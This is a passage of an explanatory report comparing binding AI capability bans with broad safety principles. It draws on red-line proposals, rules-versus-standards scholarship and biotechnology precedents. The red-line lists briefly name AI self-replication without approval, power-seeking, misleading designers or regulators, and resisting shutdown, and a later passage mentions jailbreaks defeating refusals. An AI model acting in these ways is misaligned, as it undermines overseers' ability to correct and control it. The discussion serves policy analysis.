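# Binding bans on specific AI capabilities compared with general safety principles

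## What is the difference between banning a capability and stating a safety principle?

Governments that want to limit the dangers of artificial intelligence can forbid something definite, such as releasing a system that helps people design biological weapons. They can also state a general principle, which is a broad aim such as keeping AI safe or keeping humans in control, and leave developers to decide what it requires. A capability ban makes it illegal to build or release a system that can do a defined thing, while a use ban makes it illegal to use a system for a defined purpose. Lawyers have long debated a similar choice between precise rules and open standards such as "reasonable care".

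General-purpose AI models make the choice harder because they can perform many tasks and companies build them into many products. A law on medicines covers products with a known purpose. But *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) points out that training fixes what a general-purpose model can do, every product built on the model inherits those abilities, and no single product reveals them all. Legislators therefore have to decide whether to regulate the model itself or its uses.

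### How the demand for red lines arose

Campaigners and scientists use the term "red line" for a limit that no AI system or user may cross. An early list came from Beijing in March 2024, where Chinese and Western researchers met for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains five limits. No AI system should:

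- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance;
- take actions that unduly increase its own power and influence;
- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction;
- autonomously carry out cyberattacks that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other four lines.

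The Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed the statement, according to Silicon UK's *AI Researchers In West, China Identify AI 'Red Lines'*. The signatories also wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain levels of computing power or capability, and put the burden of proof on developers.

Later in 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 27 countries and the European Union signed a ministerial statement on AI safety, and 16 developers signed voluntary commitments. The companies promised to publish thresholds at which they would consider a severe risk intolerable unless they had adequately reduced it. Two years later, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes the resulting thresholds as largely qualitative.

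The campaign for a treaty began on 22 September 2025, during the United Nations General Assembly, with the Global Call for AI Red Lines. It urges governments to agree on "clear and verifiable" limits by the end of 2026, with robust enforcement mechanisms already in place. More than 300 prominent figures have signed it, including 15 winners of Nobel or Turing prizes. The organisers do not endorse any particular line and leave exact definitions to scientists and diplomats. Their examples include bans on letting AI make nuclear launch decisions and on systems that humans cannot shut down once they lose control of them. They think any treaty needs a list of prohibitions, a way to audit compliance, and an independent body to oversee it. The deadline now looks out of reach, because in late November 2026 the UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, was still asking countries to develop a framework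 for AI risks within a year (Euronews, *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year*, 2026).

The Future Society, a non-profit that helps to run the campaign, continued the discussion in London on 4 December 2025. At a closed session of the Athens Roundtable on AI and the Rule of Law, 76 experts from 16 countries discussed which risks nobody should ever permit. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* groups their answers into seven areas: threats to human rights and justice; manipulation and harm to children; AI that escapes human control; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; hacking; AI that runs essential services such as power grids by itself; and weapons that kill without human control, along with the danger that AI escalates a conflict. The specific red lines won notable support but not full consensus. Many participants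 warned that red lines could become symbolic without technical means of verification. They broadly preferred to work through existing coalitions, procurement rules and sectoral laws rather than wait for an ambitious treaty.

### Narrow or broad, binding or voluntary

The Global Call asks for both precision and enforcement. A text can be narrow or binding without being both, but public debate often pairs the two qualities, contrasting a strict law on a specific practice with a vague ethics charter.

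The United Kingdom has enacted a narrow, binding limit. Section 72 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a tool for creating sexual abuse images of children, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The prohibition is conditional, because the Act provides defences for police work, the intelligence services and the communications regulator, Ofcom. Parliament left the section to take effect later than the Act itself.

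A law can be broad and still binding. In negligence cases, for example, courts decide whether someone took reasonable care. The nearest international equivalent for AI is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention, which opened for signature in September 2024. It legally obliges the states that join it to ensure that AI systems are compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, but leaves them wide discretion over what to require of developers.

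Some limits are narrow but voluntary. The Global Call for AI Red Lines cites one from OpenAI's internal safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. If a model reaches a critical level of ability in offensive hacking, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. States make such pledges too. In 2024 the leaders of the United States and China agreed that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons, but they did not sign a treaty.

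UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI, which all 193 member states adopted in 2021, is the best-known broad and voluntary text. It consists mostly of general principles, but it also calls for a ban on social scoring (rating people by their behaviour) and on mass surveillance. Because one document can contain both, it makes more sense to classify individual provisions than whole documents.

Schwab and colleagues surveyed AI provisions in twenty jurisdictions, including the European Union, that host no developer of the most advanced models. Only 22 percent of the provisions they found are in binding law. Three-quarters of the binding instruments do not define general-purpose AI, while careful definitions appear mostly in guidance and strategy documents. These findings are hard to reconcile with the assumption that more binding texts are also more precise. However, the survey leaves out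 company pledges and military AI, and defining the systems a text covers is only one part of making it narrow.

If companies obey a narrow statute but ignore a broad charter, that alone does not show whether the statute's wording or its penalties made them comply, because the two documents differ in both. To test the effect of wording, researchers would need to compare a narrow law with a broad law, or a narrow pledge with a broad pledge. Testing the effect of legal force would mean comparing a law and a pledge with the same requirements.

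Differences in subject matter can also make the comparison misleading. The campaign's organisers describe red lines as the lowest common denominator on which states can agree. If legislators mostly write narrow bans where hardly anyone objects, as with sexual abuse images of children, those bans may last because of that agreement rather than their precise drafting.

### One hazard in four wordings

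A narrow prohibition can target what a system is able to do, how it behaves, what people do with it, or the harm that results. The table applies each approach to AI help with biological weapons.

| Target | Possible wording | Who must comply | When an authority can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | No one may release a model that can substantially help a person design a biological weapon | The developer | Before release, if tests reveal the ability |
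| Behaviour | A model must refuse every request for help with a biological weapon | The developer | Before release, if testers get past the refusals, or later, if users do |
| Use | No one may use AI to develop a biological weapon | The user | Once somebody makes the attempt |
| Outcome | No one may cause a biological attack through the development or use of AI | Anyone whose conduct led to the harm | After the attack |

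Three of these wordings resemble proposals in the public debate. The Beijing scientists' line on weapons of mass destruction concerns capability. At the UN Security Council in September 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called for agreements banning the use of AI to develop biological weapons, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (2026). *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, gives the behavioural version, under which developers must build systems that refuse such requests even when a user tries to trick them.

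If a model knows enough biology to guide a novice through making a weapon but refuses everyone who asks, its developer has broken a capability ban but not a behavioural rule, a use ban or an outcome ban. If an extremist then finds a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round the refusals, and starts work on a pathogen, the developer has also broken the behavioural rule and the extremist has broken the use ban. No one breaks the outcome ban until people are harmed. However, the capability ban would also keep the model from vaccine researchers with a legitimate need for it. A behavioural rule could allow for them, and the essay on the OECD site leaves room for this because the refusals it describes are aimed at unauthorised users.

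Campaign documents do not always distinguish capabilities from behaviours. The Global Call for AI Red Lines divides its examples into uses and behaviours, but explains behaviours as "what the AI systems can do", which is closer to defining capabilities. The distinction matters in practice because a developer who trains a model to refuse has changed its behaviour but may have left its knowledge in place.

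The British offence is another borderline case. It covers things made or adapted *for use* in creating abuse images, so whether it applies depends on their purpose. It does not clearly cover a general image model that somebody could misuse this way. Participants at the Athens Roundtable discussed a stricter rule, under which advanced systems open to the public must not be able to generate such material.

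Legislators have so far favoured banning conduct over banning capabilities. In their survey, Schwab and colleagues found that prohibitions address what people do with a system nearly four times as often as what a system can do. They conclude that enforcement has to wait for harm. That seems slightly too strong for use bans, since police can arrest someone who is still preparing an attack. But enforcement does have to wait until somebody acts, and by then many people may have the model.

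### The case for each approach

Supporters of bans begin with irreversible harms. Fines and lawsuits come after the event, so they are little use against an engineered pandemic. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* therefore compares AI developers with nuclear plant operators, who must show an extremely low probability of failure before they may start a reactor. A definite prohibition also gives companies, regulators and judges the same text to work from. States that distrust each other may still agree on a short list of catastrophes they all want to avoid.

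The case for principles is that a general duty to keep systems safe already covers hazards its drafters did not foresee, whereas a list of banned capabilities has to be amended to include them. The Future Society, although it campaigns for red lines, accepts that nobody can anticipate every unacceptable outcome of a general-purpose system.

Precision also has drawbacks. In interviews with 25 researchers for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), one participant said that the more concrete a red line becomes, the more "decoupled" it is from the danger that motivated it. Another expected fixed thresholds to look "pretty silly" in hindsight. A former researcher at a leading AI company fairly described the trade-off, calling red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". People still disagree about how well a dangerous capability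 can be defined and tested. Five participants clearly preferred transparency to rigid thresholds, and some of them wanted mandatory reporting. Mandatory reporting is itself a specific legal duty, so they objected to fixed limits on capability, not to binding law.

### What would count as lasting, and as enforceable

Durability means how long a limit stays in force with its content intact while technology, governments and interests change. Relevant evidence includes when legislators adopted, amended or repealed a provision, what exceptions they added, and whether its definitions still cover the systems people use. For a company's pledge, the evidence includes its successive published versions.

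A limit's age alone is weak evidence of its strength, because a charter can survive for decades without ever requiring anyone to give anything up. Better evidence comes from cases where a limit came to work against the interests of someone with the power to remove it. An amendment can preserve a limit, as when a legislature revises a technical threshold so that it still covers the same danger. Raising the threshold to let a product through weakens the limit.

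A rule is enforceable if a body with the necessary power can detect a breach, prove it and penalise it. Evidence of this would include a named authority and a way to detect breaches, followed by a record of investigations, penalties and withdrawn products. Police forces will enforce Britain's separate offences on "nudification" tools, which create fake intimate images of people, and the Home Office's *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026) gives them guidance. Many AI rules have no identifiable enforcer. Schwab and colleagues found that almost none of the bodies in their sample that were set up to evaluate AI systems have the power to act on their findings.

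If a ban has never led to a prosecution, perhaps everyone is obeying it, or perhaps nobody is checking for violations. Telling these apart requires an independent measure of the forbidden conduct, such as outside tests of released models or incident reports. Voluntary pledges carry no legal penalty of their own, so they need a looser test based on whether outsiders could notice a breach and whether customers, investors or employees have ever penalized a company for one.

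## When should a precise rule work better than a broad standard?

A speed limit of 60 kilometres an hour is a rule, because drivers know in advance exactly what the law forbids. A duty to drive with reasonable care is a standard, and drivers may learn what it required only when a court reviews their conduct. In the 1970s economists began to treat the choice between the two as a question of cost. Ehrlich and Posner (1974), in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking*, argued that precision is useful because people can predict how courts will treat them and settle more disputes without a trial. They weighed these benefits against the cost of gathering information and agreeing on wording, and the harm done when the wording fits badly or goes out of date.

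*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) focuses on timing. Legislators give a rule its content before anyone acts, whereas courts give a standard its content afterwards. Under a rule, the legislature works out most of what conduct is acceptable once, but under a standard every company that wants to comply must work it out for itself, as must the judge in every dispute.

### Counting the cases

Suppose a rule costs 10 units to draft and 0.1 each time somebody applies it, while a standard costs 1 to draft and 0.4 per application. After *n* cases, the rule has cost 10 + 0.1*n* and the standard 1 + 0.4*n*. The totals are equal at 30 cases, and after that the rule is cheaper.

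| Number of cases | Total cost of the rule | Total cost of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 5 |
| 30 | 13 | 13 |
| 100 | 20 | 41 |

A case here means any occasion when someone needs to know what the law requires, including when a company's lawyers check a product before release. A precise rule for advanced AI may therefore be worth drafting even if few disputes are likely to reach a court. Few companies build the most capable models, but they face the same legal question with every new model and every major update.

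The example assumes that the rule never needs rewriting. If technology changes so fast that legislators must redraft the rule after every 20 cases, each version costs 12 units over its life, while applying the standard to the same 20 cases costs 8. In the long run, a version is worth writing only if it lasts for more than 33 cases. A rule that goes out of date quickly is therefore expensive even if every version works well.

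Precedent can also lower the cost of a standard. When a court decides what reasonable care means for one kind of conduct, later courts and companies can follow the decision, and the standard gradually becomes something like a rule. If the first ten cases cost 0.4 each and later ones only 0.1, the standard's total after those ten is 4 + 0.1*n*, which is always less than the rule's. On these figures it would be better to start with a standard and let the courts make it more specific, although people would have to go through the first ten cases before they had that guidance.

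A standard that asks only for reasonable precautions also gives developers a reason to exaggerate what a safety precaution would cost, and courts usually know less about that cost than they do. A fixed requirement removes the reason to exaggerate.

### When the wording misses the danger

Drafters of a rule have to pick a feature they can describe, and that feature only roughly matches the harm they want to prevent. A law against releasing any AI model that can write a computer virus would be over-inclusive, meaning it would forbid harmless things, because security companies use the same ability to test their clients' defences. It would also be under-inclusive, meaning it would miss harmful things, because a model that cannot write a virus might still find a weak point in a hospital's network.

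A precise rule can also be easier to avoid, because people can see exactly what it covers. Kaplow (1997) notes in *General Characteristics of Rules* that simple commands invite schemes to get round them. The developer in the example might remove virus-writing from the model and sell it as a separate add-on. Neither product would break the law, but a customer who bought both would have the forbidden tool. Courts applying a broad duty of care could consider the combined effect.

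A detailed rule need not fit cases any worse than a standard that judges apply with equal care. In his 1992 article, Kaplow distinguishes between when a law gets its content and how detailed it is. Legislators can write a rule with many exceptions, and a court can apply a standard crudely, so a fair comparison holds the level of detail constant. The detailed rule will take more work to draft, however, and the drafters have to foresee the exceptions.

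For some products, the forbidden feature is almost the same thing as the danger. *The AI Red Line Challenge* (Randolph and Rotenberg, 2024) cites two American product bans as precedents for red lines in AI. In 1988 the Consumer Product Safety Commission banned lawn darts, heavy pointed darts thrown at a target on the grass, after they had killed a few people. The Food and Drug Administration later banned powdered medical gloves because exposure to them risked illness or injury. An inspector can recognise either product on sight, and hospitals can buy gloves without powder. But nobody can tell what an AI model can do by looking at it, and the ability that makes it dangerous may also make it useful. The two bans are therefore good evidence that regulators can prohibit a product, but weaker evidence that they can prohibit a capability.

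### Braithwaite's case for principles

In *Rules and Principles* (2002), the Australian criminologist John Braithwaite argued that rules give more certainty when the conduct is simple and stable and no large economic interests are at stake, but that principles tend to give more when the conduct is complex and changing and large interests are involved. He was disputing the usual view that a legislature has to choose between the certainty of rules and the flexibility of standards.

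Tax law is his main example. Wealthy taxpayers hire advisers to find a gap between two precise rules, the legislature closes it with a third rule, and the advisers look for gaps around the new one. After some decades each rule may still be clear when read alone, but nobody can say with confidence how they all apply to a complicated transaction, and the taxpayer can often choose which rule to come under. A principle that taxes income according to its economic substance offers fewer gaps to exploit.

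Braithwaite wanted to keep rules, but under principles. His companion paper, *Making tax law more certain*, proposes that legislators make a few overarching principles binding, including one against tax avoidance, and then write sets of rules for the most common transactions as worked examples of those principles. A principle would override any rule that conflicts with it. The paper also discusses what to do if judges slip back into their old habit of putting the rules first.

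Other tax specialists have made similar arguments. *The coherent principles approach to tax law design* (Pinder) describes how the Australian government began to draft some tax provisions as principles, and argues that the result can be more certain, simpler and more flexible than detailed drafting. *Defining Taxpayer Responsibility* (Freedman) defends a general anti-avoidance principle at a time when company directors were claiming a duty to pay as little tax as the law allowed. *Responsive Regulation, Tax Compliance, and Tax Avoidance* (Duff) supports combining rules and principles but calls general anti-avoidance rules notoriously difficult to apply, especially in common-law countries whose tax statutes already consist of detailed rules. A legislature that adds a principle to existing detailed rules may get much less certainty than one that starts with the principle.

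The best measurements come from nursing homes. In 1987 Australia adopted 31 broad standards for them, covering such things as residents' dignity and a "homelike environment". Critics called them motherhood statements. Braithwaite and Braithwaite (1995), in *The Politics of Legalism*, tested whether inspectors could apply them consistently. An experienced nurse visited each of 50 sampled homes at the same time as the government's inspection team, without discussing the standards with them. The nurse and the team then each rated the home on every standard as "met", "action required" or "urgent action required".

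Before the raters had seen each other's results, their total scores had a reliability coefficient of 0.93, where 1 would mean perfect consistency. It rose to 0.96 after they compared notes. Even on the standard for a homelike environment, they gave identical ratings in 88 percent of homes. Easy cases do not explain this agreement, since inspectors found fewer than half of the homes compliant on 12 of the 31 standards. Braithwaite and Braithwaite had expected American ratings to be more reliable than Australian ones. From these data and from watching inspections in both countries, they concluded that the Australian ratings were much more reliable, although American inspectors had far more detailed guidelines.

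The study is strong evidence against the idea that vague wording must lead to arbitrary enforcement. It is weaker evidence for Braithwaite's later claim about large interests, because government, industry, unions and consumer groups had negotiated the Australian standards together, and nursing-home owners rarely went to court over them. No one was funding teams of lawyers to challenge the words "dignity" and "privacy". The ratings also agreed only within each state, and inspectors in different states may have read the same standard differently. Even within a state, agreement doesn't show that the ratings were accurate, since two inspectors can share the same mistaken view of a home.

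### What a broad standard needs in order to work

The Australian inspectors shared a professional background and spent an average of six and a half hours in each home. AI regulators may have neither advantage. The law firm Gowling WLG points out that principles work for English solicitors because most of them can already tell acceptable conduct from questionable conduct. That shared understanding may be limited in AI, where two developers could read "keep humans in control" and sincerely build very different systems. The firm still thinks principles may be the least bad option in a fast-moving field.

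A principle also needs a regulator that can question a company's reading of it. In *Principles-Based Securities Regulation in the Wake of the Global Financial Crisis*, Ford blames part of the crisis on principles that lacked an effective regulator. She recommends strengthening the regulator rather than rushing into detailed rules. That advice is hard to follow where the regulator has few staff and the companies control most of the information.

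A broad standard also lets a regulator require very little, because it leaves the regulator to decide what safety requires. Research for the UK Government on goals-based and rules-based regulation lists tighter limits on the regulator's discretion among the advantages of rules, along with clearer accountability for results. Those limits matter a good deal in AI because governments want both to restrain the leading companies and to see them succeed. If a statute forbids a specific act, a minister who wants to allow it has to change the law in public.

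### Detection, proof and penalties

The clearest rule will not deter a company that expects never to get caught. Economists estimate the deterrent effect of a law by multiplying three things:

**Expected penalty = chance of detection × chance of proof × size of penalty**

A broad duty can deter almost as well as a narrow ban, even with less than half the fine and a lower chance of proof, if inspectors notice more breaches. Suppose a narrow ban carries a fine of €35 million, and an authority has a 5 percent chance of noticing a breach and a 90 percent chance of proving it once noticed. The expected penalty is 0.05 × 0.9 × €35 million, or about €1.6 million. Suppose a broad duty carries a fine of €15 million, and the chance of proof is only 50 percent because lawyers can argue about what the duty means. If inspectors have better access to the company and notice 20 percent of breaches, the expected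 penalty is 0.2 × 0.5 × €15 million, or €1.5 million. The two fines match fixed sums in the EU's AI Act.

Precise wording raises the chance of proving a violation but not of detecting one, which depends on inspectors, testing, reporting duties and protection for employees who speak up. In the example of the narrow ban, wording that made proof certain would add less than €0.2 million to the expected penalty, while doubling the chance of detection to 10 percent would add about €1.6 million. Legislators who have already written a fairly clear ban would therefore do better to work on inspection next than to refine the definitions.

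The expected penalty also has to exceed the company's gain from a breach. If breaking the narrow ban is worth €5 million, the authority needs to detect about 16 percent of breaches before the fine alone makes compliance more profitable. The formula leaves out damage to a company's reputation and orders to withdraw a product, either of which may cost more than the fine. It also assumes that companies calculate rationally. Under a vague standard, some will take excessive precautions because each one lowers their risk of liability, while others will take too few in the hope that a court will side with them.

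### From principles to rules in frontier AI

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, apply this debate to frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems at least as capable as the most advanced existing ones. They place rules and principles at two ends of a spectrum. A requirement that systems be "safe and secure" is near the principles end. A requirement to test models for dangerous capabilities according to a set protocol is near the rules end, as is a requirement to train them with reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that adjusts a model according to people's ratings of its answers. A law that names one training technique risks being too specific, because it may oblige developers to keep using that technique after they have found a better one.

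They recommend starting mostly with binding principles, having regulators and outside experts watch closely how developers comply, and urgently building up regulators' skills. They would write some requirements as rules from the start. They also ask who should fill in the detail of each requirement, which legislators can decide separately from how detailed the requirement should be.

Schuett and colleagues base this advice on seven assumptions. They assume that the risks are poorly understood and change quickly, and that many safety practices are still new. They also assume that developers are in the best position to improve those practices and can cope with legal uncertainty, but have incentives that differ from the public interest. Finally, they assume that regulators lack expertise and information, and find it easier to judge a company's practices than to write detailed rules. They accept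 that anyone who rejects these assumptions may have reason to prefer more rules.

The expected shift towards rules follows from the assumption that researchers will learn which tests and safeguards work. Regulators can then write these into rules, and companies no longer have to work them out for themselves. In the earlier example, the drafting cost would fall and each version of the rule would last longer.

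Braithwaite's theory gives a reason to doubt that the shift will go very far. He argues that detailed rules create loopholes when a subject is complex and a lot of money is at stake, and regulators can learn a great deal about AI without changing either condition. The shift will probably go further for some requirements than for others. Protection against the theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, could settle into fixed rules fairly soon because it resembles ordinary computer security. Tests for dangerous abilities may need revision for as long as those abilities keep growing.

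Oversight is the more immediate difficulty. Principles give discretion to developers whose incentives Schuett and colleagues distrust, so Schuett and colleagues' plan depends on someone who can challenge how developers use that discretion. Hardly any of the evaluation bodies that Schwab and colleagues surveyed could do so. A government that adopted the principles but postponed supervision would leave developers to judge their own conduct.

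### Harms that nobody can learn from

Courts refine a standard by deciding cases, usually after something has gone wrong. This is tolerable for a product like lawn darts, but an engineered pandemic could kill millions of people before a court heard the first case.

Suppose a catastrophe would cause a loss of 10,000 units, and leaving the matter to a standard adds a one percent chance of it in the first case. The expected loss is 100 units, ten times the cost of drafting the rule, so a rule that prevented it would be worth writing even if it applied only once. Over-inclusion also becomes easier to accept, because a ban that blocks nine harmless models for every dangerous one still does more good than harm if the catastrophe it prevents would cause a loss greater than the value of all ten models.

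Yet this argument supports deciding early more directly than it supports precise wording. A regulator can apply a broad standard before anything goes wrong if the law requires the regulator's approval first. American law, for example, requires new medicines to be safe and effective, and the Food and Drug Administration decides what those broad terms mean for each drug before doctors can prescribe it. A similar system for AI would fit the assumption that regulators are better at judging practices than at writing rules. It could also catch dangers missing from any list of bans.

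Advance approval works only if the regulator understands the system and is willing to refuse it. The regulator may yield to commercial or military pressure, and a fixed prohibition is harder to argue around. For irreversible harms, the choice between a ban and advance approval therefore depends partly on whether legislators are more likely to leave the capability that causes the harm off the list than officials are to approve a system they should have stopped.

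A legislature could guard against both by adapting Braithwaite's scheme, combining a general duty not to release catastrophically dangerous systems with a list of specific prohibitions. It would need to drop Braithwaite's provision that the principle overrides the rule when they conflict, because this would allow a developer to admit that its model has a banned capability but argue that the model is safe. That flexibility is useful in tax law, where a court can correct a mistake later. For a model that could help start a pandemic, the developer would have to comply with both the prohibition and the general duty.

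## When have biologists obeyed their own guidelines, and when have the guidelines failed?

In 1974 biologists agreed to postpone certain genetic experiments, and their colleagues around the world complied. In 2018 a Chinese researcher, He Jiankui, announced the birth of two girls whose genes he had edited as embryos, which his government's guidelines had forbidden for fifteen years. Both limits were narrow and neither carried a criminal penalty, so differences in wording cannot explain much of why biologists obeyed the first and He broke the second. Comparing the two cases can therefore help show what else leads people to follow a guideline.

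### The pause of 1974

Recombinant DNA joins genetic material from different sources, often different species. In the early 1970s Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was working with genes from a virus linked to tumours. A colleague worried that the new molecules might get into *E. coli*, a bacterium that is used in laboratories and lives in the human gut, and Berg paused the work. By the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen, Herbert Boyer and others had moved a gene for antibiotic resistance into *E. coli*. Scientists at a conference that year asked the National Academy of Sciences to look into the hazards, and the Academy asked Berg for help.

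In *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (1974), Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to defer two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would link DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that copies itself. They asked only for caution in other work with animal DNA. They admitted that the risk was potential rather than demonstrated, and that scientists might have to abandon some worthwhile experiments.

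Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everyone observed the pause. There were no inspections, so some breaches could have gone undetected, but the claim is plausible. Only a few groups could do the experiments, and Cohen and Boyer, who had the most to gain from carrying on, signed the letter. The signatories also proposed an international meeting early the next year, so nobody had to give up the work indefinitely. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, so commercial interest already existed, but there was little time for commercial pressure on the agreement to build.

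### From Asilomar to the NIH Guidelines

In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California, with lawyers advising and 16 journalists watching. They decided, though not unanimously, that most of the work should resume. *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out the general principle that containment should match the estimated risk as closely as possible, and described four levels of precaution. The lowest meant laboratory coats and no eating at the bench, and the highest meant air locks, showers and treatment of the exhaust air.

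The participants also listed a few experiments that nobody should do yet, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. They accepted that no classification could anticipate every situation, so they made each investigator responsible for judging whether a case needed more protection. The result looks much like the scheme Braithwaite later proposed for tax law, with specific rules under a general principle. Unlike his scheme, it was weakened by the fact that the people subject to the rules had written them. Senator Ted Kennedy complained that the scientists "were making public policy, and they were making it in private".

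In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds most American medical research, turned the recommendations into formal guidelines. These were stricter than the Asilomar version, according to the Federal Register notice *Guidelines. Recombinant DNA research*. They assigned each type of experiment a level of physical containment, from P1 to P4, and a level of biological containment, from EK1 to EK3. At EK2, for example, researchers had to use bacteria so weakened that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory, a requirement that a laboratory can test.

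### Why laboratories complied

The National Library of Medicine attributes the Guidelines' success partly to scientists' sense of professional duty and their habit of taking guidance from NIH committees. It also credits funding, because NIH paid for the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects and could withdraw its support. The library is part of NIH, so it is not a neutral judge of how well the system worked, but the importance of funding is clear from the rules themselves.

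The 2024 NIH Guidelines require an institution that receives NIH money for recombinant research to apply them to all such research on its premises, whoever funds it (NIH, 2024). If one project breaks them, NIH can suspend funds for that project and for other recombinant work at the institution. If a laboratory has a $500,000 grant and its university receives $50 million from NIH for this kind of research, a breach in that laboratory puts up to a hundred times its own grant at risk. The university and colleagues in other departments therefore have a strong reason to watch for breaches.

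The Guidelines require each institution to have a biosafety committee, which must approve many experiments before they start. Anyone may report a suspected breach, and institutions must tell NIH about significant violations and accidents within 30 days. A funding condition of this kind falls somewhere between law and soft law. Breaking it doesn't lead to prison, but a named body can detect a breach and impose a serious loss of funding.

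Compliance also became easier. Experience suggested that the dangers were much smaller than people had feared, and NIH kept adjusting the rules, with a major revision in December 1978 and further changes about every three months in the years after that. The 2024 edition lists 28 amendments since mid-1994. This flexibility helped the Guidelines survive, but it also means their history doesn't show whether scientists would have obeyed the strict rules of 1976 for decades while competitors profited from ignoring them.

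### Whom the Guidelines did not reach

At first the Guidelines bound only research that NIH supported. Other federal agencies later agreed to require compliance from the researchers they funded, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982). Government lawyers concluded that the President could not regulate privately funded laboratories by executive order unless a statute allowed it. Members of Congress proposed legislation in the 1970s, but none of it passed. Some states and localities made their own rules.

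Many companies submitted their work to NIH voluntarily. The Guidelines still have a section for these companies, which includes protection for trade secrets. Taking part could help a company gain credibility with the public, but a company could also decline without losing a grant.

The same gap appears in American policy on gain-of-function research, which makes viruses or other biological agents more dangerous. In July 2026, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* prohibited federal funding for experiments that could have serious consequences for society and that have, or are likely to have, any of seven listed effects, such as making an agent spread more easily. Researchers who fail to recognise and report such work can lose their grants and become ineligible for federal life-science funds for up to five years. But according to a footnote, stopping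 all of this research would require a statute, and institutions without federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to adopt equivalent oversight.

In one respect the new policy is weaker than the older Guidelines. A university that receives federal funds must report dangerous gain-of-function work paid for by somebody else, but the policy only encourages it to stop that work. The policy's much more detailed definition helps the funding agency decide which projects to refuse, but the agency can still withhold only its own money.

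This matters for AI because the companies that build the most capable models raise most of their money privately. A government could attach safety conditions to its contracts with them, but a company could refuse the contract and keep developing its models.

NIH now plans to replace the Guidelines altogether. The draft that NIH (2026) released for comment in August would extend oversight to naturally occurring organisms that cause human disease and remove genetically modified plants from its scope. NIH wants to define the covered work by its hazard to people rather than by technique. After fifty years, the original definition missed dangerous experiments and covered harmless ones. The draft would replace that definition but keep the means of enforcement, which is to make compliance a condition of funding.

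### How He Jiankui got round China's rules

Heritable genome editing means changing the DNA of an embryo, egg or sperm and starting a pregnancy with it, so that the child can pass the change on to later generations. In 2003 China's science and health ministries issued ethical guidelines that forbade it. Researchers could not let embryos develop beyond 14 days or implant genetically modified embryos in a person or an animal (Library of Congress, 2018). *Legal reflections on the case of genome-edited babies* (Liu, 2020) describes a separate rule on assisted reproduction that also banned manipulating the genes of embryos for reproductive purposes.

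The wording of China's 2003 guidelines was clear enough, but the sanctions were weak. Zou, Li and Tao (2025), in *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China*, found that penalties under rules of this kind often amounted to official criticism or a warning. Breaking the guidelines carried no specific charge or sentence. Supervision was left to ethics committees inside hospitals and research institutions, whose members often held several other posts there and had no relevant training.

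He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, secretly began assembling a team in June 2016. *Making sense of it all* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2021) reproduces the findings of the official investigation. Between March 2017 and November 2018, He Jiankui used forged ethics-review papers to recruit eight couples in which the man had HIV and the woman did not. Chinese rules barred people with HIV from assisted reproduction, so the team had healthy volunteers take the blood tests in the men's place. The consent form described the project as AIDS vaccine research.

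He Jiankui's team edited the embryos to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that HIV uses to enter cells. The team had little medical reason to do this, because they also washed the father's sperm, which already prevents infection. Neither of the twin girls had the intended change, and the procedure altered other parts of their DNA. He Jiankui announced the births on YouTube on 25 November 2018, and a third child was born later.

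On 30 December 2019 a court in Shenzhen convicted He Jiankui and two colleagues of practising medicine without a licence. He Jiankui received three years in prison and a 3 million yuan fine. One colleague received two years and a 1 million yuan fine, and the other a suspended 18-month sentence and a 500,000 yuan fine. The judges also found that the three had deliberately violated research regulations and medical ethics, but implanting edited embryos was not itself a crime. Townsend (2020) points out in *Human genome editing* that licensed doctors who did the same thing might have committed no offence.

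### What China changed

Article 1009 of the Civil Code that China adopted in May 2020 is broad and binding. Under it, research on human genes and embryos must follow the relevant laws and regulations and must not "endanger human health, offend ethics and morals, or harm public interests".

The criminal law is much more specific. The legislature adopted the change on 26 December 2020, and it took effect on 1 March 2021, according to NPC Observer's *Criminal Law Amendment (XI) of the People's Republic of China*. In the English translation given by Xue and Shang (2022), in *Governance of Heritable Human Gene Editing World-Wide and Beyond*, the new article punishes anyone who "implants any genetically edited or cloned human embryo" in a person or an animal. It also covers putting an edited or cloned animal embryo into a person. The penalties depend on the circumstances:

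| Wording | Penalty |
|---|---|
| "if the circumstances are serious" | Up to three years in prison or a shorter form of detention, together with a fine; or a fine alone |
| "if the circumstances are particularly serious" | Three to seven years in prison and a fine |

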